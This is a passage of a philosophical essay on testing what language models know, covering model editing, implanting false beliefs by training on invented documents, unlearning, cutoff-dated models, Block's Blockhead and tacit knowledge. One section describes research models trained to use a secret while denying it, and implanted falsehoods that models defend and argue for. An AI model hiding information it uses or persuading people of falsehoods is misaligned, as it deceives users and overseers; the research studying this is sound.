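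Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine recent editing methods on two models. After an edit that made English Darrieux's mother tongue, the models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and did the same when the sentence ended "is *not*". They also answered "English" after an edit saying that her mother tongue was *not* English. All nine methods failed in this way on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits link a name to a word and bypass the meaning of the sentence. The result counts less against editing if the same models also mishandle "not" with facts they learned in ordinary training.

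Editing one fact can also change others. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes changes to other facts about the same subject from changes to facts that seem unrelated but have similar internal representations. Because an edit can cause these unintended changes, a tester should compare the edited model with one that has an equally large edit to an unrelated fact.

Newer kinds of model have the same difficulty. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied Cohen and colleagues' tests to two models that write by filling in masked words. In the most careful comparison, one model got the logical consequences right a third of the time and the other half the time, but these results covered only nine edits in the first and eight in the second. Weight editing gives good evidence that certain weights affect an answer, but it is so far a poor way to make a model that lacks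 a fact.

### Training on invented documents

A model that learned a falsehood the way it learned everything else might be better at inferring what follows from it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each false fact, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

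Slocum and colleagues also had to decide what else would be true if the false fact were, such as whether a year would still be as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. This is Goodman's problem about what to hold fixed. They dealt with it by writing a several-paragraph description of a world containing the false fact, and all the documents described that world.

One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the true figure is 350°F. To see how far the model applied it, the researchers asked for three kinds of work:

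- a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven;
- an explanation of something the fact would affect, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery;
- a rough estimate, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

Models trained on the documents generally used the false temperature in all three. Models given only a persuasive description in the prompt did too, but a leading weight-editing method did badly.

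Only the models trained on documents kept to the falsehood under pressure. The researchers told the models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, asked them to find the error in a text, and had another model argue against them for four turns. The trained models mostly kept to the falsehood and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model, while models with the falsehood in the prompt often abandoned it. Letting a second model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer made no consistent difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to get the same effect with fewer resources, by training a model to treat facts in its prompt as if it had read documents about them. This worked better than a plain prompt, but the model still abandoned the facts when people challenged them.

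The method has limits. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The more obviously false a claim was, the less firmly training instilled it.

Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models, using a probe trained to separate ordinary true and false statements. It classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, also trained on other implanted facts, detected most of the falsehoods in a smaller model. It missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training, and three of five plausible inventions about earlier events. A model may still believe a falsehood that a probe detects. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and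 the probe may have detected that difference instead.

Implanting a fact in a model can show that its answers depend on that information. If the model estimates a higher maintenance budget for a bakery after learning a higher baking temperature, it must be using the temperature in its estimate. But this doesn't show that the model would fail without the information, because a false belief can do more harm than ignorance. If it didn't know the temperature, it might still estimate the budget well from what other small businesses spend.

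The three kinds of test also don't rule out luck. If an event the researchers had invented turned out to have happened, the model could pass them all with a belief that was true only by accident.

### Deleting a fact after training

"Unlearning" methods are meant to leave a model ignorant of a fact rather than mistaken about it. The model is trained further so that it stops giving certain information but keeps its other abilities. If this worked perfectly, the model would meet the condition "if S did not know p".

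Knowledge that developers thought they had deleted from a model has often turned out to be only suppressed. The model no longer gives the information in reply to ordinary questions, but its weights still contain it. Edits have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues cite work in which edited models tended to revert to their earlier knowledge.

It is as if a programmer had made the delivery program answer "no record" to questions about Mill Bridge, while its route planner kept reading the entry. The trucks would still avoid the bridge on Sundays. A tester who trusted the "no record" answer would wrongly conclude that the program can plan these routes without knowing about the closure.

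A failure is ambiguous too. The model may fail at A after the deletion because it needs p for A, or because the training taught it to avoid the whole subject, whether or not A requires p. Putting p in the prompt helps to separate these cases, as it does in behavioural experiments. But if the model then succeeds, the tester can conclude only that it had not used p before, not that it had *lacked* p. Such a result supports the claim that the model does A by using p, but leaves open whether it could do A without knowing p.

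### Leaving the fact out of training

A model that never learned a fact can't be hiding it. One way to make such a model is to train it only on text from before a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX*, which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists others, including Ranke-4B, whose versions have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers built ChronoGPT to study forecasting with models that hadn't been trained on the outcomes.

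*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model of about 7 billion weights trained on English text from before 1913. The researchers tested it and similar models on 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025, asking questions about the events and measuring how well the models predicted text about them. Predictions generally started to get worse around the cutoff date of each model's training text and were worse overall for later events, as expected of models that had never read about those events.

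A few right answers about later events would not prove that a model was trained on later text, because a model can sometimes infer facts it has never read. Halley's Comet appeared in 1910 and returns about every 76 years, so a model trained only on text from before 1913 could correctly say that the comet would return around 1986, even though none of that text reported the return.

Leaks are also possible, and the researchers say their measurements can't rule them out. A modern account of an old event may have got in among the older books. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff, reports using a language model to sort books by date, and any book the sorting model dated too early could introduce later knowledge. Conversely, a model may fail to recall an event that was in its training data.

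The greater difficulty is that these models lack too many facts at once. If TypewriterLM couldn't plan a trip from London to New York by air, that might be because its training text included nothing about transatlantic airlines, jet aircraft or Heathrow Airport. We could not learn from its failure which of these facts the task requires. Consecutive yearly versions of ChronoGPT differ by only a year's worth of text, but that text still contains an enormous number of facts.

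Developers can instead filter the training text by subject and keep everything else up to date. But the more connected a fact is to other facts, the harder it is to remove by itself. Suppose a developer deleted every sentence that says Paris is in France. The remaining text would still mention the French president's residence in Paris and the trains that reach Lyon from Paris without crossing a border, and a model could infer the missing fact from these. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete so much about France that the model would lack a great deal of other knowledge too. The cleanest comparisons therefore use facts that nobody could infer from general knowledge, such as a telephone number or an arbitrary secret.

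### Models that use a fact and deny it

It is easier to add an isolated fact to a model than to remove a connected one. The original model then plays the part of the one that lacks p. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three kinds of model in this way and also trained them to deny what they had learned:

- One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
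- Another gives advice suited to a user of one sex, while denying that it has any information about the user's sex.
- The third follows an instruction that appears in code in its prompt, but will not reveal what the instruction says.

The first two started from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and the third from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training of the first two, so that the secret would not affect everything inside the model.

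The first two kinds of model had to infer the secret from 300 conversations of hints and guesses, or from 500 questions whose answers depended on the user's sex, because neither the training examples nor the prompts stated it. A model can therefore learn a fact from text in which nobody states it, so a developer who filters out a fact has to worry that the model will learn it anyway.

Cywiński and colleagues then gave each model a new task that requires the secret. For the second kind, the task was to choose between two answers to a question where the right choice depends on whether the user is a man or a woman. They compared three versions:

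1. the original model, without the secret;
2. the model trained to have the secret and deny it;
3. the original model with the secret stated in its prompt.

The original models performed at or near chance. The trained models did far better, about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt. This is a nearly ideal counterfactual test, because the original models' success with the prompt shows that they had lacked only the secret. The result is weaker for the coded instruction, since the original Llama could already decode some of it.

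The researchers trained versions of the same original model for male users and for female users. If all the users had been women, a model that already gave everyone advice suited to a woman would have seemed to know the user's gender. A habit the original model already had can't explain success in both versions.

When asked directly, the trained model says it has no information about the user's sex. An ordinary model would say the same, truthfully. The answer is almost no evidence either way, because we would expect it whether or not the model had the information. The model's choice of advice is much better evidence, because without the information it would do no better than guessing. The denial would deserve more weight only if we had reason to think a model with the information would admit it, but the researchers trained this one not to.

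Other evidence supports the verdict. Cywiński and colleagues asked a smaller model to guess the secrets. Its guesses improved when it was given readings from the trained models' activations, but generally not when the readings came from the original models. Getting the trained model to finish a sentence that began to reveal the secret worked even better, and led to the right answer over 90 per cent of the time for the user's sex and the coded instruction.

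Since the researchers chose the secrets, they know which answer the counterfactual test ought to give. They can therefore use the models to check the test itself, which gives the right answer where simply asking the model gives the wrong one. But the check covers only easy cases. Each secret came from one short round of training, and the researchers expect that facts a model picks up in ordinary training may be spread more widely through it. They also knew which task would bring the secret out. A tester with no reason to suspect that a model had information about its users' sex might never ask a question whose answer depended on it.

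## Systems organised unlike a human knower

If a woman can chat about Paris for an hour and answer every question her friends think of, we accept that she couldn't do this without knowing that it is the capital of France. We have learned from long experience that people can't prepare a reply to every possible question, and that someone who forgets a fact usually goes wrong wherever it matters. But a machine might have a prepared reply to everything, or lose a fact in one conversation and keep it in the next. Even in people, brain damage can leave a fact available for one task and not for another.

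### A reply for every conversation

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes in detail how an imaginary machine, Blockhead, would work. People could type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. A huge team of programmers goes through them and keeps those that read as a conversation in which one side always says something sensible. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on.

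The machine replies sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it, though he allows that these could differ from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their psychology worked differently, if they traded with us, enjoyed our films and wrote for our journals.

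Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a tree, with a branch for each thing the judge might say and one reply on each branch. Suppose the judge opens with "What is the capital of France?" and the machine prints "Paris". If a tester deletes that reply, the machine can no longer answer the question as an opening remark, but conversations that open any other way are unchanged. If the judge says "Good morning" first, the same question still gets the answer "Paris", because that reply is on another branch. The machine can also still answer when asked which way the trains run from Lyon to the capital. A person who had forgotten the capital of France would have trouble with all of these questions.

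The tester could then delete every reply that depends on Paris being the capital. But nothing in the machine connects these replies, so the tester would have to read the conversations and pick them out. The machine would then fail at exactly the questions whose answers were deleted, which shows only that it can't give answers it no longer has. The second premise is informative only if the tester removes something other than the performance itself.

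The knowledge behind the answers belonged to the programmers, who would have written "Lyon" if they had thought Lyon was the capital. By Moses's definition, a cash machine can know that a customer has good credit, so the table might count as knowing too. But that definition leaves out how a system produces its behaviour, which is what Block's example is about.

### Why the size of the table matters

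An obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, though he admits this figure is arbitrary. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, not even an imaginary machine could have that capacity without being intelligent. He adds that a smaller machine might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. For example, its programmers could limit the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or combine a few trees with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program.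 That program imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and printing stock replies.

The size of the table is more reassuring to a tester, who isn't trying to define anything. A language model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is fewer than one for each of Block's 10¹⁵ sensible sentences, let alone for each conversation. If such a model can talk about anything for an hour, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

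But this argument works only when the test covers a wide range of tasks. A table with 1,000 wordings of the question for each of 200 countries, at 100 characters an entry, would take up about 20 megabytes and fit easily on a phone. A system using it could pass a thorough exam on capital cities, including reworded questions. So a system far too small to be Blockhead could still look up stored answers, as Blockhead does, for the few facts a tester asks about.

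Someone could try to exclude Blockhead by requiring that a system's storage or computing needs not grow exponentially with the length of a conversation. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it is a requirement about the system's internal workings. It also leaves open what else those workings should be like.

### A language of one hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested a way to distinguish systems that are organised differently inside. Wright (1986) explains and criticises it in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, in which every sentence combines one name with one predicate, giving 100 sentences. If "a" refers to John and "F" means "is bald", the sentence "Fa" means that John is bald.

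One speaker might have learned the meaning of each of the 100 sentences separately. Another might have 21 principles: ten for what the names refer to, ten for what the predicates mean, and one that says a sentence is true if the predicate applies to whatever the name refers to. Both speakers understand every sentence, so you couldn't tell them apart by testing them in the language.

Evans proposed looking at how speakers gain and lose their understanding. Suppose each speaker has learned only ten sentences, which between them use every word once, and can tell names from predicates. Later, when they know the whole language, each loses one stored item:

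| | Speaker with a list | Speaker with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences understood after learning ten | 10 | 100 |
| Sentences lost with one item | 1 | 10 |

If the speaker with principles forgets what "a" refers to, she loses only the ten sentences that contain "a". If the speaker with a list lost ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten would share a word is about one in 870 billion.

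This kind of evidence was unavailable for Blockhead because its replies about Paris share nothing that a tester could remove. Where the evidence is available, the tester can remove more than the answer to a single question. For example, a tester can remove what a speaker learned about "a" from one sentence and check whether she also fails with nine others.

By Evans's definition, a speaker tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if, for any predicate whose meaning she tacitly knows, she is disposed to judge that the sentence joining it to "a" is true if and only if the predicate applies to John. The disposition has to be a real internal state, and the same state must cause her judgements about all ten sentences.

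Wright points out that this account has 21 principles but only 20 internal states. This is probably because each state, as Evans defines it, already includes how its word combines with words of the other kind, so the principle for combining words has no state of its own. A tester would find no separate part to remove for that principle, although the speaker follows it in every sentence. Some of what a system knows may lie in the way its parts work together.

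Wright's main objection is that the evidence shows a shared cause but not what the cause means. One could explain the same pattern of loss by keeping the list of 100 meanings and adding that a single physical state contributes to every sentence containing "a". Similarly, a blown fuse can put out ten lamps at once, although the fuse contains no information about any of them.

A tester can distinguish a state that holds a shared fact from one that acts like a fuse by changing the state instead of removing it. Suppose a small change makes all ten sentences about Harry instead of John and leaves their predicates as they were. A fuse couldn't do that, because it can only turn the lamps on or off. The result would be good evidence that the state determines whom the sentences are about, though Wright could still ask why a theory of *meaning* should describe such states.

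Even so, Evans did not think these states were beliefs. A rat that avoids a food that once made it sick seems to believe the food is poisonous, but this "belief" only leads it to avoid the food. A person who believes a substance is poisonous may avoid it, hide it from her children, give it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what she wants. The state concerning "a" is more like the rat's, since it only helps the speaker understand sentences. Finding a shared state rules out a list, but it doesn't show that the system can use the information for anything else.

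### Tacit knowledge in neural networks

Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a general account of tacit knowledge, which Budding applies to language models. She places it between two extremes. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if it has the rule written down and looks it up. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever happens inside. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally well to a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils. Tacit knowledge requires three things:

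- *Semantic description.* The system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- *Causal systematicity.* If a group of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single internal mechanism accounts for all of them.
- *Syntactic structure.* The inputs in such a group share a physical property that brings this mechanism into play.

Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". It has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is only if it uses one mechanism for every sentence about the tower. Blockhead fails this condition because it has a separate entry for each conversation.

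Davies denied that typical neural networks could have tacit knowledge, because they lack syntactic structure. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity that varies with context, so its pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from its pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same mechanism will handle both, so the network may not be causally systematic either.

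Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this is enough to trigger the same processing. She may be conceding more than she has to, because most language models start by giving a word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs and adjust the list to the context only later. In these models, Davies's stricter condition may therefore hold for a repeated word, though different words for the same thing would still need Budding's weaker condition.

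Her evidence for causal systematicity is the Eiffel Tower edit, which carried over to reworded prompts. She calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layer where the fact seemed to be. The mechanism may be spread over several layers, or several layers may do similar work, as in some networks where other parts compensate when one is removed.

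A more serious difficulty is that the edit took effect only when a prompt named the tower. This suggests that the model uses one mechanism for prompts that name the tower and another for prompts that name the city. A language model may therefore have more structure than a list of 100 sentences and less than a speaker with 21 principles. Budding makes a good case that some models have tacit knowledge of how to answer a certain group of questions, but a fact about the tower is also relevant to questions outside that group.

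A system might lose abilities exactly as a human knower would without being a knower itself. Block imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. If you forgot the capital of France and a tester changed the simulated brain to match yours, the computer would make the same mistakes as you. Block thinks it would still not be intelligent, because it would be calculating the paths of particles and not thinking about France, though many people would disagree.

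### When one task shows the information and another does not

People with brain damage can sometimes use information for one task but not for another that seems to need it just as much. In the 1970s, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied D.B., a patient who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation. D.B. said he couldn't see anything in most of the left half of his field of vision. But when asked to guess, he could point fairly accurately to lights there and usually tell a horizontal line from a vertical one. This condition is now called blindsight. A tester who only asked D.B. what he could see would have missed that he had this information.

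Some people with amnesia learn from events they can't remember. The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described in 1911 how he hid a pin in his hand and pricked a patient as they shook hands. The next time he offered his hand, she pulled hers back, although she couldn't recall the incident. Henry Molaison, who could hardly form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, got better over several days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had done it before. Molaison may have gained only a skill. Claparède's patient is more likely to have had information about a fact, though she might have acquired only a reflex.

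*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes a split-brain patient. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of his brain, usually to treat severe epilepsy. When he is shown a picture of a chicken on his left and a shovel on his right, he says that he sees a shovel. But when someone gives him a toy chicken and a toy shovel and asks for the one that matches what he sees, he hands over the chicken. Another patient, D.F., could not say at what angle a slot was cut or turn a card to match it. But when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached out.

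D.F. plausibly could not post the card, or match it to the slot, if she had no information about the slot's angle. But her failure at matching does not show that she has no such information. It is natural to treat the two tasks as tests of the same thing because a healthy person who can do one can do the other.

Elga and Rayo propose that we always describe a subject's information relative to a task. They do this with what they call an access table, which lists the information available to the subject in each kind of situation. Here are three of their examples:

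| Subject | Task | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| D.F. | Match a card to the slot | None about the angle |
| D.F. | Post the card | The slot is diagonal |
| Jack | Name the apartment where Beatrice Ogden lives | She lives in 23-H |
| Jack | Name the person in 23-H | None that helps |
| Witness | Pick the culprit from a line-up | He had a thin, bearded face |
| Witness | Help an artist draw him | He had a fat, beardless face |

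The witness's case shows that "information" in this sense can be false. Calling her confused isn't enough, because a second witness who picked out beardless men and described bearded ones to the artist would be just as confused but would behave differently. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn the idea into a decision theory in which one mind has a separate set of probabilities for each kind of choice.

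An access table with a separate row for every question could be useless, because it would be a list of answers much like Blockhead's. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be fine enough to account for as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a systematic description. This suggests a way to measure how fragmented a system is. If the table stays short as the tester invents new questions, the system probably uses the same information for many purposes, but if nearly every new question needs a new row, the system is closer to Blockhead.

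A gap in the table can also have different causes. An ordinary phone book contains the same listings as one sorted by number, but finding the owner of a number in it means reading hundreds of pages. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts Elga and Rayo's approach with an alternative that, as its title suggests, concerns how a thinker processes what it represents. A tester can often tell whether processing is the problem by allowing more time. A language model that fails to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son might go through a list of film stars and name each one's mother. If it then finds Tom Cruise, it had the information but couldn't retrieve it quickly. More time would probably not help D.F. match the card.

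### Does the subject know?

One objection is that an access table doesn't answer the question it was supposed to help with, which is whether the subject knows p. The table shows only that the subject has access to p for one task and not for another.

Elga and Rayo hold that a belief goes with a cluster of dispositions, and that we should ascribe it when the subject's table predicts enough of them. They reject the simpler rule that a subject believes p whenever p appears in some row of its table. They don't say how many dispositions are enough. Ryle's view of knowledge leads to a similar difficulty. Longworth (2025) explains in *Knowledge as a Capacity* that, for Ryle, to know something is to be able to do many different kinds of thing. Someone who can do only some of them falls between knowing and not knowing, and there may be nothing more to discover about whether they know.

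This is a small loss for the counterfactual test, because the test always concerns a particular task. The word "knows" is more useful when somebody has to rely on a system for untested tasks. If I hear that my guide knows the bridge is closed, I expect him to avoid it, warn others and answer questions about it. A table with two rows gives me no reason to expect any of this. So Elga and Rayo's proposal describes a fragmented system more accurately, but a tester has to fill in more rows before anyone can use the table to predict what the system will do.

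In one example of the reversal curse, GPT-4 usually answered correctly when asked who Tom Cruise's mother is, but often failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Jack has much the same trouble with apartment 23-H, yet most of us would say that he knows who lives there, because we expect him to recognise Beatrice Ogden's name at once if somebody says it. If GPT-4 could reliably pick out Pfeiffer's son from a list, we could reasonably say that it knew the fact, as Jack does. If it did no better than chance, it would be more accurate to say only that it could answer questions about who Cruise's mother is. Potemkin cases, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, should be treated the same way.

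### Deciding where the system ends

So far the subject of the test has been clear, but many language models now work with search engines, files of notes and other models. What such a system could do without knowing a fact depends on which of these we count as part of it.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised a similar question about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

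Clark and Chalmers think it adds an unnecessary step to say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. We don't explain Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory.

Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person can look up as part of that person's mind. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it says without checking. He also wrote the address there because he had accepted it earlier, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

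The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing doesn't become part of a mind just by being connected to one in the right way. They also point out that marks in a notebook get their meaning only from the way people use them, whereas they think mental states have meaning of their own.

The counterfactual test can't settle this disagreement. Otto would fail to find the museum without the page with the address, just as Inga would fail without her memory of it. He would also fail without his reading glasses, and nobody thinks the glasses know where the museum is. But losing the glasses would affect everything he reads, whereas losing the page would affect only his trips to the museum. This difference shows that the information is on the page, but not whether the page is part of Otto.

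Suppose a catering company's assistant consists of a language model and a file of notes. The model has written in the file that a customer is allergic to nuts, and it plans her menus without them. If a tester deletes the note, nuts start to appear in her menus. If the tester restores the note and replaces the model with another, the new model also leaves out nuts. The model and the file together have the information, though neither model has it in its weights.

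These conclusions are compatible as long as the tester keeps track of which system each one describes. The test is valid only if S is the same system throughout. If the *assistant* can plan safe menus and could not do so without the information, it does not follow that the *model* knows about the allergy. A company deciding whether to serve the meals should test the assistant with its file, while a researcher who wants to know what the model learned in training should remove the file.

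Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the file can reasonably be counted as part of the assistant, at least if the model wrote it, reads it every time and relies on it. The case for a search engine is weaker because the model did not write or accept the pages the engine finds, the pages may change overnight, and the model often has reason to doubt them.

A system may rely on another agent for skill as well as facts. Block describes Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. If either grandmaster stopped playing, Jones would have no idea what to do. An assistant that forwards every hard question to another model depends on that model in the same way. Block contrasts his machine, Blockhead, with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions. A tester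 can detect a radio by cutting the connection, but Blockhead would carry on as before because its programmers did all their work in advance.

In a system with several agents, it may be impossible to find one that has the fact. Suppose one program has the information that Mill Bridge shuts on market days, and another that market day is Sunday. Neither has the information that the bridge shuts on Sundays, but they keep the trucks off it on Sundays by exchanging messages. If a tester deletes either piece of information, or only blocks the messages, the trucks get stuck.

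In computer science, a group has "distributed knowledge" of whatever it could work out by pooling its members' information. By that definition, the two programs still know about the Sunday closure after the tester blocks their messages, but by Stalnaker's standard they don't, because they can no longer use the information to guide the trucks. A tester who examined each program separately would find that neither knew when to avoid the bridge, and would wrongly expect the trucks to get stuck even when the messages were getting through.
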